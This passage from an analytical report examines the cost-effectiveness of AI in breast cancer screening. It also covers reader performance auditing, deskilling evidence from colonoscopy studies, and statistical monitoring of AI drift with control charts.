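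Adding that step would not change the ranking. If each discussion cost as much as two readings, the step would add about £10 per woman over her years of screening. Leaving it out would be poor value, because about 4,100 more women would be recalled per 100,000 screened. At the model's price of £68 for an ultrasound scan, one scan for each of them would also cost about £10 per woman invited, before any biopsies. To get the results in the table, a programme would therefore still need enough radiologists to judge the cases of one woman in 18.

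AI alone also does better in the model than it did in the trial. In the Stockholm trial overall, it found 1.6% fewer cancers than two radiologists, but in the model it finds 1.7% more at screening than two people do. Hill and Roadevin applied the trial's results separately by age and breast density, which may explain the reversal, though Dembrower and colleagues found no significant differences between such groups. If AI alone found 1.6% fewer cancers in the model too, the model's other results suggest there would be about 15 more deaths per 100,000 than with two people, rather than ten fewer.

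In the published paper, AI alone is the most cost-effective choice. But EEPRU's *Theme 4*, an undated summary of the same project from a health economics unit at Sheffield, recommends one person plus AI. It reports that AI alone led to more deaths and "would not be acceptable in practice".

### What does a reading cost?

Nearly all of the saving comes from the lower cost of reading each screen. Hill and Roadevin put a human reading at £25.11 and an AI reading at £5.91, made up of a £2.02 licence fee and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff time. Replacing two human readings with AI therefore saves £44.31 per screen. Seven invitations between the ages of 50 and 68 count as 5.2 after discounting, and if 70% of them lead to a screen, that makes about 3.7 screens per woman. The saving is then £163 per woman, close to the model's estimate of £160.

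A reading cost of £25.11 is very high. The paper gives a radiologist's average salary as £113,962, which is about £90 an hour over the 1,260 hours that Hovda and colleagues count as a Norwegian radiologist's working year. At that rate, £25.11 would pay for 17 minutes of a radiologist's time, but the average Norwegian reading takes 41 seconds. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, used €2.70 per reading, based on 29 readings an hour. An outside company would charge €4.80, or about £4, which they consider comparable to the cost of a reading in Britain.

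The NHS figure roughly equals a radiologist's whole salary divided by 4,500 readings a year. Norwegian screening radiologists averaged about 5,200 readings each in 2024, and reading took up only 9% of radiologists' time at the breast centres. If the NHS figure was calculated this way, it overstates the savings from AI because it includes pay for many hours of biopsies and clinics that AI would not shorten.

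The next table repeats the comparison with cheaper readings, leaving everything else in the model as it was.

| Cost of one human reading | AI alone | One person plus AI | Two people plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25.11 | £161 | £35 | −£68 |
| £15 | £87 | −£2 | −£68 |
| £4 | £6 | −£43 | −£68 |

One person plus AI is better value than two people only if a reading costs more than about £16. For AI alone, the break-even cost is about £3. Suppose a reading costs £4, each death loses five QALYs, and AI alone finds slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists, as it did in the trial. The existing double reading is then worth about £7 more per woman than one person plus AI, and £10 more than AI alone. These estimates are rough, and the differences are too small to settle the choice, but they do mean that a programme should establish its own reading cost before relying on the published ranking.

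A shortage of radiologists is a reason to use a figure above £4. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists in the UK. If an hour spent reading normal mammograms delays a biopsy for a woman with a lump, that hour is worth more than the radiologist's pay. The right figure would then be the value of the delayed work, but the model doesn't include an estimate of it.

### Why do Singapore and Sweden give different answers?

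*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that one radiologist plus AI is the most cost-effective arrangement. Its model simulates 10,000 women over 50 years, with 40% attending screening.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69.1% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
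| Specificity | 95.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| False alarms | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,096 |
| QALYs gained | – | 15.9 | 72.0 |
| Change in cost (Singapore dollars) | – | −316,000 | +1,350,000 |

At the price Goh and colleagues chose, 50,000 Singapore dollars per QALY, the net benefit per woman is about 111 dollars for one radiologist plus AI and 225 dollars for AI alone, so their conclusion doesn't follow from that price. Switching from a radiologist plus AI to AI alone costs about 29,700 dollars for each additional QALY, so keeping the radiologist is the better choice only for a payer who values a QALY at less than that. This is hard to see in their results because they compared each arrangement with double reading. They also give reasons outside the calculation for preferring a radiologist, including the burden of false alarms and public reluctance to accept fully automated screening.

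AI alone therefore gives the most health for the money in both models. In the NHS model it saves money and barely changes health, while in the Singapore model it costs more and improves health. One reason for the difference is accuracy. The Singapore accuracy figures come from validation studies of FxMammo. In those studies, the software was far more sensitive than two radiologists but also raised many more false alarms, and nobody dismissed its flags. In Stockholm, the consensus meeting dismissed most of the software's false alarms. Goh and colleagues found that specificity affected their results more than any other input.

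The estimated value of finding a cancer differs even more. Each additional cancer found at screening adds about 2.5 QALYs in the Singapore model and about 0.1 in the NHS model. Differences in treatment or survival between the two countries seem unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap, so at least one model's estimate of the benefit of early detection is probably badly wrong.

Lyth and colleagues modelled a less drastic arrangement, used at Linköping University Hospital in Sweden, in which two people read examinations with a Transpara score of 8 to 10 and one person reads the rest. Per 1,000 women screened from age 40 to 74, this saved €59,320 and gained 10.8 QALYs compared with double reading. The saving came from treating fewer advanced cancers, not from radiologists' time, because the 11,810 readings avoided were worth €20,703 and the AI licence cost €20,840.

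That result depends on Lyth and colleagues' assumption that each additional cancer found at screening meant one fewer interval cancer, which roughly halved the interval cancer rate in their model. In the final MASAI results, published later, the increase in cancers found was much larger than the drop in interval cancers, and the confidence interval rules out a halving. The model therefore probably overstates both the savings and the health gain.

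Human readings also give much more health for the money in the Swedish model than in the NHS model. In one scenario, the AI cleared exams with scores up to 7 without a reader, and one person read the rest. This reduced screening costs by about €29,900 compared with the Linköping arrangement but lost 5.6 QALYs, so the extra human readings in the Linköping arrangement cost about €5,300 per QALY. That figure is low because readings are cheap in this model and each cancer that radiologists find avoids expensive treatment later.

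### How much radiologists' time is there to save?

Hovda and colleagues estimated how much radiologist time Norway would save if AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. They used staffing and reading data from 2024, when no AI was in use, so the saving is a projection. Reading would fall from 9% to 4.5% of radiologists' work at the breast centres, which would free up a fifth of one radiologist's post at the average centre.

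More recalls could easily cancel this saving. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would be enough. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI may therefore be finding more cancer.

*An economic scenario analysis of implementing artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2025) found that AI was unlikely to be cost-effective if it added €3 to the cost of each examination and detected no more cancer than radiologists alone, even with only one radiologist per examination. If AI added only €1, the costs were about equal. If AI reduced interval cancers by 5%, it was cost-effective whatever price the payer put on a QALY.

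Freeing a fifth of a radiologist's post saves money only if the centre can cut spending on overtime or outside readers, or leave a vacancy unfilled. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how the radiologist uses the time. It may be very valuable at a centre with a waiting list for biopsies, but a few spare minutes scattered through the week may produce no benefit.

### Costs that the models leave out

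Hill and Roadevin assume that AI finds harmless cancers (overdiagnosis) no more often than radiologists do. One person plus AI gains only 19 QALYs per 100,000 women. If unnecessary treatment reduces a woman's health by half a QALY, that gain would disappear if 38 of the 219 additional cancers found at screening, about one in six, were harmless. AI would then no longer improve health, though the ranking by money would hardly change.

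The NHS model allows £3.89 per screen for AI, which includes some monitoring, based on a pilot project. Hovda and colleagues also list local validation, pilot testing and continuing quality checks, which take up the time of radiologists, physicists and computing staff. Much of this work costs the same however many women attend. If this work cost £100,000 a year at a centre that screens 15,000 women, it would add nearly £7 per screen, more than the model's allowance for AI. With AI alone, a programme would also have to pay people to read a sample of the cleared images. Reading 5% of them twice would add about £2.50 per screen at the model's prices.

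The models assume that accuracy stays the same for decades, although a vendor may replace its software several times in that time. Each new version may need a new threshold and fresh validation. The licence fee may also rise once a programme has no readers to fall back on. Hill and Roadevin found that AI alone still ranked first when AI costs doubled, but if the starting price were £4 per reading, doubling it would put AI alone behind double reading.

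Some women may stay away from screening if no person looks at their mammograms. Hill and Roadevin assume that none would, and they cite estimates that attending screening lowers deaths from breast cancer by 21% to 38%. At those rates, a fall in attendance of one to three percentage points would offset the ten deaths that AI alone prevents in their model.

A programme that keeps one human reader can return to double reading by finding more hours. If it has let its readers go, it must recruit and train new ones while women wait for results. Keeping readers is therefore a kind of insurance, whose value the models in effect set at zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a one in ten chance that the software will have to be withdrawn, and that rebuilding the service from nothing would cost £100 million more than expanding it. The insurance would then be worth £10 million. Hill and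 Roadevin's figures put the advantage of AI alone over one person plus AI at about £21 million for each year's new invitees, so the insurance would be worth about half of that.

### Is another trial worth its cost?

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much a payer should spend to reduce uncertainty before making a decision. The value of research depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much the wrong decision would cost.

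Under the Norwegian threshold, for example, AI is worth buying if it reduces interval cancers by at least 5%. MASAI's estimate was a 12% reduction with a wide confidence interval, which implies roughly a 70% chance that the true reduction is above 5%. Suppose that adopting AI gains £4 per screen if the true reduction is above 5% and loses £3 if it isn't. Adopting it now is worth 0.7 × £4 − 0.3 × £3, or £1.90 per screen on average. A programme that knew the true reduction would adopt AI only if it was above 5%, which is worth 0.7 × £4, or £2.80 per screen on average. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, 90p per screen.

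England performs about 1.95 million screening mammograms a year, so knowing the answer would be worth about £1.8 million a year. If the decision mattered for ten years, that would total nearly £18 million, compared with the £11 million that EDITH will cost. But if EDITH took six years to report, only four years of benefit would remain, worth about £7 million. The value would be lower still because a real trial leaves some uncertainty. However, EDITH will also answer other questions, and other countries can use its results.

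The analysis counts only the uncertainties that the modeller includes. In Hill and Roadevin's simulations, AI alone is certain to be the most cost-effective arrangement at £20,000 per QALY. Taken literally, this means that no further research could change the decision, so a trial of AI alone would be worth nothing. But their interval for the saving, £158 to £161, is far narrower than the disagreement over what a reading costs. Economists can also calculate the value of measuring a single input more precisely. Here, it might be better to start by timing readers and recording how they use the hours saved, which would cost far less than another trial.

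## When results are poor, should you retrain staff, change the procedure or replace the reader?

The economic models assume that people and software keep reading as accurately as they did in the trials. A real service may do worse, and it needs to find out why before paying for a remedy.

### Finding the fault

A reader who misses too many cancers may be poor at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or may notice the suspicious features but set too high a bar for flagging them. Sensitivity alone can't distinguish these faults. Sensitivity and specificity together can, because they give d′, the measure of separation from the experiment with coloured dots:

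d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reader | 75% | 95% | 2.3 | None |
| Reader A | 60% | 98% | 2.3 | Threshold too strict |
| Reader B | 85% | 90% | 2.3 | Threshold too loose |
| Reader C | 60% | 95% | 1.9 | Poor separation |

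Readers A and C miss the same share of cancers but need different help. Reader A separates cancer from healthy tissue as well as anyone, so feedback or a new recall rule may be enough. If Reader C flagged more women until sensitivity reached 75%, specificity would fall to about 89%, more than doubling the false alarms. C needs training, better images or a second reader who is good at finding the cancers C misses. If none of these works, the service should consider replacing C. The formula assumes bell curves of equal width for ill and healthy women, so small differences in d′ mean little.

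One year of ordinary work measures a reader's threshold much more precisely than their separation. England requires each reader to read at least 5,000 cases a year. At English detection rates, 5,000 cases include about 44 cancers, so a sensitivity of 75% would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The false-alarm rate is based on nearly 5,000 healthy women, and its standard error is only 0.3 points.

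A screening team can perform poorly even when its individual readers are good. A service can check for this by comparing each reader's first opinion with the final decision. If a reader had flagged many of the missed cancers, arbitration is at fault, as may have happened with some of the cancers that the AI check recovered in Aberdeen. If readers do well unaided but worse with AI marks, automation bias is a likely cause, and the service should change how or when it shows the marks.

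When all the readers miss the same cancers, the problem may be the images. English centres check their mammography machines, display screens and reading-room lighting every month.

### Which remedy is worth its cost?

Suppose a service screens 10,000 women a year, 75 of whom have cancer. Its sensitivity is 68% and its specificity 98.5%, compared with 75% and 97.5% at similar services. The shortfall of about five cancers could be chance, because a service with ordinary sensitivity would do this badly about one year in 12. But its false-alarm rate is too far below theirs to be chance. Its d′ is 2.6, the same as theirs, so its threshold is probably too strict.

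The value of a remedy is the errors it avoids minus the resources it uses. As before, a false alarm counts as 1, a miss as 60 and a reading as 0.01. An hour of staff time also counts as 1, since assessing a recalled woman takes about an hour. The effect of the new recall rule follows from d′, and the other figures are invented.

| Remedy | Additional cancers found | Additional false alarms | Other costs | Net benefit per year |
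|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recall rule with feedback | 5.25 | 99 | 60 | 156 |
| Training to recognise cancers | 2.6 | 0 | 150 | 6 |
| Third reader for every image | 4 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| AI in place of the second reader | 3 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

The AI's other costs are 120 for the licence and additional arbitration, minus 100 for the readings it saves.

The new recall rule ranks first here because it corrects the actual fault. Training looks poor partly because the table counts its whole cost in one year. If the improvement lasted three years, the net benefit would be about 106 a year. The benefits can't be added together, because the remedies would find many of the same cancers. If a miss were only as bad as 20 false alarms, every remedy in the table would have a negative net benefit, and the service should adopt none of them.

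### Audit, test sets and training

Readers in England have their results audited every year and take an annual test called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), according to *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016). Their centres also review interval cancers every month. A test set can contain far more cancers than a reader normally sees in a year, so it measures how well the reader tells cancer from non-cancer more precisely than routine work does. But because every reader has to take part, there is no comparison group for measuring how much the audit or the test improves detection.

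Some evidence on training comes from colonoscopy, in which a clinician called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which trainees found more adenomas, growths that can become cancer, after more than 140 supervised procedures and went on to outperform consultants. In another study, trainees' detection rates did not change after their first 300 procedures. Practice seems to help beginners most, so having an experienced reader do more of the same work may achieve little.

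Pedersen and colleagues also tested whether using AI trains endoscopists. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The rate afterwards was not significantly higher than the rate before once the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). AI helped these endoscopists while they used it, but they don't seem to have learned from it. The six experienced endoscopists did not improve even while using it.

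In contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures. With so few people, differences in talent could easily explain the result.

Inexperienced endoscopists may be the best candidates for AI support. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres with high detection rates, reported that AI did not significantly raise the share of patients found to have an adenoma, but that junior endoscopists benefited. But most of the additional adenomas were tiny, and detection of advanced ones was similar with and without AI.

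### Why a good test score may not carry over to the clinic

Readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 American radiologists over nine months. They added the cases so slowly that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. Nine months after this part ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%.

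| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible enough to detect. The pattern suggests readers raise their threshold when disease is rare. The d′ calculated from these figures was also lower in the clinic (1.4 compared with 1.8), but with only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, that difference could be due to chance.

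Besides the difference in prevalence, a false alarm in the laboratory harms nobody, which may have encouraged the radiologists to flag more. Evans and colleagues point out that a clean comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer. Laboratory work does support their explanation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

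A service should therefore not treat a reader's sensitivity on a test set as their sensitivity in the clinic. Slipping cases with known diagnoses into routine work, as Evans and colleagues did, would give a better estimate, and they suggest it as a method of audit. The service would have to keep the invented patients out of its official records and avoid delaying any real woman's result.

Laboratory researchers have reduced the effect by showing people a burst of images with many targets before they search for rare ones. A clinic could try this by showing readers a short set of known cancers at the start of a session, though Evans and colleagues say that practical remedies still need testing in clinics. A clinic could also reword the software's recommendations. *The message matters* reports that such changes affected how well people detected cancers when cancers were rare.

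### Fatigue and the order of reading

Tiredness is an obvious possible cause of poor results when someone reads dozens of near-identical images in a row. In England, two readers usually read each batch in the same order, so if both tire, the last women in the batch get two tired readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested a cheap possible solution, reversing the second reader's order, at 46 English centres. Software randomly assigned each batch so that the second reader worked either in the same order as the first or in reverse. The trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

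The study needed to be this large because cancers are rare. The researchers hoped to find one more cancer per 2,000 women, and calculated that they would need about 1.1 million women to detect this gain. They found cancer in 0.88% of women in the reversed-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from two fewer cancers per 10,000 women with reversed order to four more. Recalls and disagreements between readers hardly differed either.

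Reversing the order failed because fatigue was not reducing detection. Individual readers found cancer about as often in the fortieth case as in the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). Their recall rate fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth case, so they raised fewer false alarms while finding as many cancers. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial doesn't show that readers can work for hours without a break.

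Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an observational study in which reading mammograms in batches, instead of one at a time, led to fewer recalls with no change in cancer detection. A service that recalls too many women could try this change of procedure before retraining staff.

Hiding the first reader's decision from the second made no visible difference in this trial. The 16 centres that did so found cancer in 0.88% of women, the same as the rest. But the centres chose their own systems, so those with blinding may have differed in other ways.

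Adding a second reader has stronger support. AHRQ PSNet's *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms from the same trial, in which a second reader increased the number of cancers found and reduced recalls. Recalls presumably fell because arbitration removed some of the first reader's false alarms. The second reader need not be a radiologist, since 143 of the 360 readers in the trial were radiographers with advanced training.

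### Does using AI erode unaided skill?

Replacing part of a reader's work with software may make that reader worse at doing it alone, which is called deskilling. The main evidence for it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks polyps. They used it only on certain dates, so the same endoscopists kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

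| | Before AI | After AI arrived, unaided | After AI arrived, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

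The study's before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and the centres' workload changed over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the analysis excluded the first 100 at each centre after AI was introduced. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients. Endoscopists may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent examining the bowel.

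The results with AI add to the doubt. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. If they had only lost some of their unaided skill, one might expect them to do at least as well with AI as they had before. This suggests that something else may have lowered their detection rates both with and without AI. But the gap could be due to chance, or the software may have made up for only part of the attention they had lost.

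Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, because detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. This could explain why the fall varied between centres, but it explains the overall fall only if detection rates across the whole group were unusually high in the months before AI. It is also unclear whether patients were harmed, since the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

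In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against attributing the study's findings to AI alone. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that endoscopists may move their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They considered this harmful only if hospitals let the skill of spotting polyps without AI disappear. Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating in their published reply.

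*Augmentation or erosion?* found only this one study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for a loss of skill and found none. In the Norwegian trial, experienced endoscopists found polyps in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after it was removed, though the confidence interval still allows a fall of about five percentage points. A Japanese study followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, while the others showed no significant change. But ordinary experience gained over three years could hide a loss caused by AI.

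The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the software is removed. Their endoscopists aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies after the removal, so the average could hide poor results in the first week or two, which would matter to a service whose software fails without warning.

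### What practice do staff need in case the AI is withdrawn?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in factories and on flight decks. A person who only monitors an automatic system loses the skills needed to take over from it, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of monitors relies on skills learned by doing the work by hand, which later generations will not have. A radiologist who learned to read before AI may cope well without it, but a service can infer little from this about how colleagues who have always had AI would cope.

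Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

How much practice readers get depends on how much reading is left for them. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year. Double reading takes 200,000 readings, enough for 40 readers to meet the English minimum of 5,000 each. If AI cleared images as it did in Córdoba, about 73,000 readings would remain, enough for 14 readers. If the AI were then withdrawn, those 14 would have to do about 14,300 readings each. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per reading, each reader would spend 163 hours a year instead of 57, which is difficult but probably possible for a while if other work can wait.

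It is less certain that they would read well. They would be used to lists from which the software had removed most of the healthy women, and would suddenly face lists in which cancer is much rarer, which makes people miss more cancers. Reading a random sample of cleared images gives them little practice at finding cancer, because at the rate seen in Córdoba, 3,200 such images would contain about two cancers.

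Giving readers complete lists, without AI, on one day in ten would be a better exercise. Each of the 14 readers would then read about 1,400 ordinary images a year, including about 11 with cancer. This would add about 12,700 readings across the programme, or 145 hours. When each reading is counted as 0.01 of a false alarm, the exercise is worth doing if it prevents just over two misses a year.

Switching the AI off completely on those days could do more harm than good, because the AI strategy in Córdoba found about one more cancer per 1,000 women than unaided double reading. In breast screening, readers can practise without women losing the benefit of the AI if the software checks the images after the readers have recorded their decisions and before any letters go out. An endoscopist can't do this so easily, because the examination is over by the time a second opinion arrives.

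### Why cancer counts are too slow for monitoring

The number of cancers is also what makes a service slow to notice that its readers or software have got worse. With 75 cancers among 10,000 screens a year and a sensitivity of 80%, the standard error of the yearly figure is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 75) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% is only about twice the standard error of one year's figure. If the service knew from long experience that 80% was normal and investigated any year more than two standard errors below it, it would detect the fall in just over half of years. Comparing one year with the previous one is even less reliable, because both figures are uncertain. To detect the fall four times out of five, the service would need about 290 cancers from before the change and as many from after it, which means nearly four years of data from each period. It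 would also have to wait for interval cancers to appear before it could calculate sensitivity.

A service therefore needs to watch figures that change sooner, such as the share of images the software flags, the share it rejects as unreadable, the recall rate and how often readers disagree. These give warning of a change, but they don't show whether it is harmful.

### Control charts

A control chart separates real changes from ordinary variation. The simplest kind plots a figure every month and draws limits three standard errors above and below its usual value. For a flag rate p among n images, the limits are

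p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In Aberdeen, the share of examinations that the software flagged rose from 13.0% to 14.6% between two studies. A programme that does 10,000 screens a year does about 830 a month, so the monthly chart's limits around 13.0% would be 9.5% and 16.5%. A lasting rise to 14.6% would stay within those limits most months, so the chart would take about a year and a half, on average, to give a warning.

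A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes faster by adding them up. Each month, the service subtracts 13.8% (the usual rate plus half the rise it wants to detect) from the observed rate, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. At the usual rate, the total keeps returning to zero. At 14.6%, it grows by an average of 0.8 points a month. If the service investigates when the total passes 4.2, it will notice the rise after about six months on average, with about as few false warnings as the simpler chart. The service can keep a second total to detect falls, which matter more when the software clears images on its own, because a fall in the flag rate may mean the software is clearing more cancers.

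### New scanners, new software and new thresholds

The service can anticipate most of these changes, because it knows when it buys a scanner or installs an update. It can test a software update on stored images before using it on patients. Suppose the service keeps the mammograms of 300 women with known cancers, and the new version misses 20 that the old one flagged but flags only five that the old one missed. A split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 250. The comparison is this sensitive because both versions read the same cancers, and it takes a day instead of several years. The stored set should also include healthy women, so that the service can see whether the rate of false alarms has changed.

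The service can't use stored images to measure the effect of a new scanner, because the old machine took them. It needs new images, and could compare flag rates on the two machines while both are in use, provided it sends similar groups of women to each.

If the flag rate has shifted, a service should find the cause before it resets anything. The usual remedy is to recalibrate by moving the threshold until the rate returns to normal. With only 2,000 images, the service can set the rate to within about 1.5 percentage points of its target, but those images would contain only about 15 cancers, too few to show whether sensitivity has also returned to normal. If a new machine makes tumours look less distinct, the software will be worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and moving the threshold can only reduce misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse. A higher flag rate may also be correct,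 for example if more of the women are attending for the first time.

### Would staff notice without a chart?

People are poor at noticing when an automatic aid becomes slightly less reliable. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automatic aid. The aid started at 75% or 90% accuracy, then either stayed there or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked its answers and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. The researchers estimated how large a fall would lead half the participants to press the button.

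| Items checked | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

People seem to have trusted the better aid more when they were unsure. With the worse aid, they noticed smaller drops in performance but also raised more false alarms. Under the fitted model, a typical participant using the worse aid had a 31% chance of reporting a failure within 100 items when nothing had changed, compared with 9% for the better aid.

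Screening is much harder than this experiment. The participants knew that the aid might get worse, could see its mistakes and had at least ten per 100 items to learn from. When software clears mammograms by itself, nobody reads them, so misses could double without any reader noticing.

Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should make their failures obvious, because people cannot watch for rare faults in a system that nearly always works. A screening program therefore needs an automatic alarm and a default response when it goes off. Vara's stop rule, which returns images to radiologists when monitored figures move outside fixed limits, follows this principle.

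### When should each remedy begin?

A service that decides in advance which results will trigger action is less likely to explain away bad ones. The following triggers are reasonable starting points, although no trial has compared them.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| A reader's recall rate leaves its control limits, but the test-set score is normal | Feedback, or a new recall rule |
| A reader scores well below peers on a test set, and again on a second one | Training on the kinds of cancer missed, then another test |
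| Several readers miss the same visible cancers | Check the images, then add a reader, human or AI, who finds those cancers |
| A reader had flagged a quarter or more of the missed cancers | Review how arbitration dismisses cases |
| Readers find fewer known cancers with AI marks than without them | Show the marks later, or change the threshold |
| Unaided detection falls on practice days | More practice without AI, and no further increase in automatic clearing |
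| The AI's flag rate leaves its control limits | People read every image until the service finds the cause |

Replacing a reader needs a stricter criterion because it is harder to reverse. The substitute should have a lower expected cost than the reader on the same set of local cases, after the reader has had feedback and any training needed to address the cause of the poor results. Otherwise the service may be comparing well-adjusted software with a person whose only problem is a threshold that a few hours of feedback could correct. Likewise, the service should adjust the threshold of poorly performing software and retest it before paying people to replace it.

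## When should a person stay in the loop whatever the calculation says?

Software can be a poor choice even when its expected cost on local cases is lower than a human reader's. Expected cost doesn't account for whether errors happen all at once, which women they harm, who is responsible for them, or whether women accept the arrangement. Any of these might justify requiring a human reader.

### When every site has the same fault

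Suppose a national programme has 100 sites, and each screens 10,000 women a year, 80 of whom have cancer. At each site, the readers have a 5% chance of a bad year, in which they miss 16 more cancers than usual. Now suppose the same software replaces the readers at every site, and it has a 5% chance of a faulty year, in which it misses 16 more cancers than usual at every site.

| | Separate readers | One product everywhere | Four products, 25 sites each |
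|---|---|---|---|
| Average additional misses a year | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Years with no additional misses | Fewer than 1 in 100 | 95 in 100 | 81 in 100 |
| Additional misses in a one-in-100 bad year | 176 | 1,600 | 800 |

A large failure causes harm beyond the missed cancers themselves, even though the three arrangements have the same expected cost and a missed cancer is no worse for a woman when 1,599 others are missed too. To find the missed cancers, the programme would have to reread a million mammograms, which would take about nine radiologists a full year at Norwegian reading speeds. Women might also stop attending screening.

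A large fault is easier to notice than a small one. If the programme normally finds 80% of cancers, or about 530 a month nationally, a fault that reduced the count to 400 would cause a drop far outside ordinary variation. Stopping the software after two months would limit the additional misses to about 270. A fault that missed only 2% of cancers would take more than two years to notice, and by then it would have missed about 360.

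A person reading every image would catch only some of the cancers the software missed. In the English experiment on automation bias, readers who saw the software's marks found only 39% of the cancers it had missed. At that rate, if the software missed 1,600 more cancers, readers would still miss about 980 of them. Using several products also reduces the worst case, as the table shows, provided they don't share the same weakness. The risk of a common fault is therefore a good reason to keep some independent check, but that check doesn't always have to be a person reading every image.

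### Who do the errors fall on?

Software that finds 80% of cancers overall might find 82% in 90% of women and only 62% in the rest. A programme could calculate the expected cost separately for each group, but it often has too few cancer cases to do so.

The evidence on breast density favours AI. In MASAI, AI raised sensitivity by about 7 percentage points overall and by 11 for women with extremely dense breasts. These women still did worse than average, but returning them to double reading without AI would probably widen the gap. The gain in sensitivity was similar across age groups, and ScreenTrustCAD found no significant differences by age or density. Results for older women are less consistent, as the mammography software used with CoDoC raised too many false alarms in women over 70.

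The Swedish results don't compare ethnic groups, and a trial of that size would provide little evidence about a small one. If a group made up 5% of the women in MASAI's AI arm, it would have included only about 21 cancers. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% in that group four times out of five, researchers would need about 170 cancers, which would require screening more than 400,000 women in total with AI. "No significant difference" in a smaller study is therefore weak evidence that the software works equally well for everyone.

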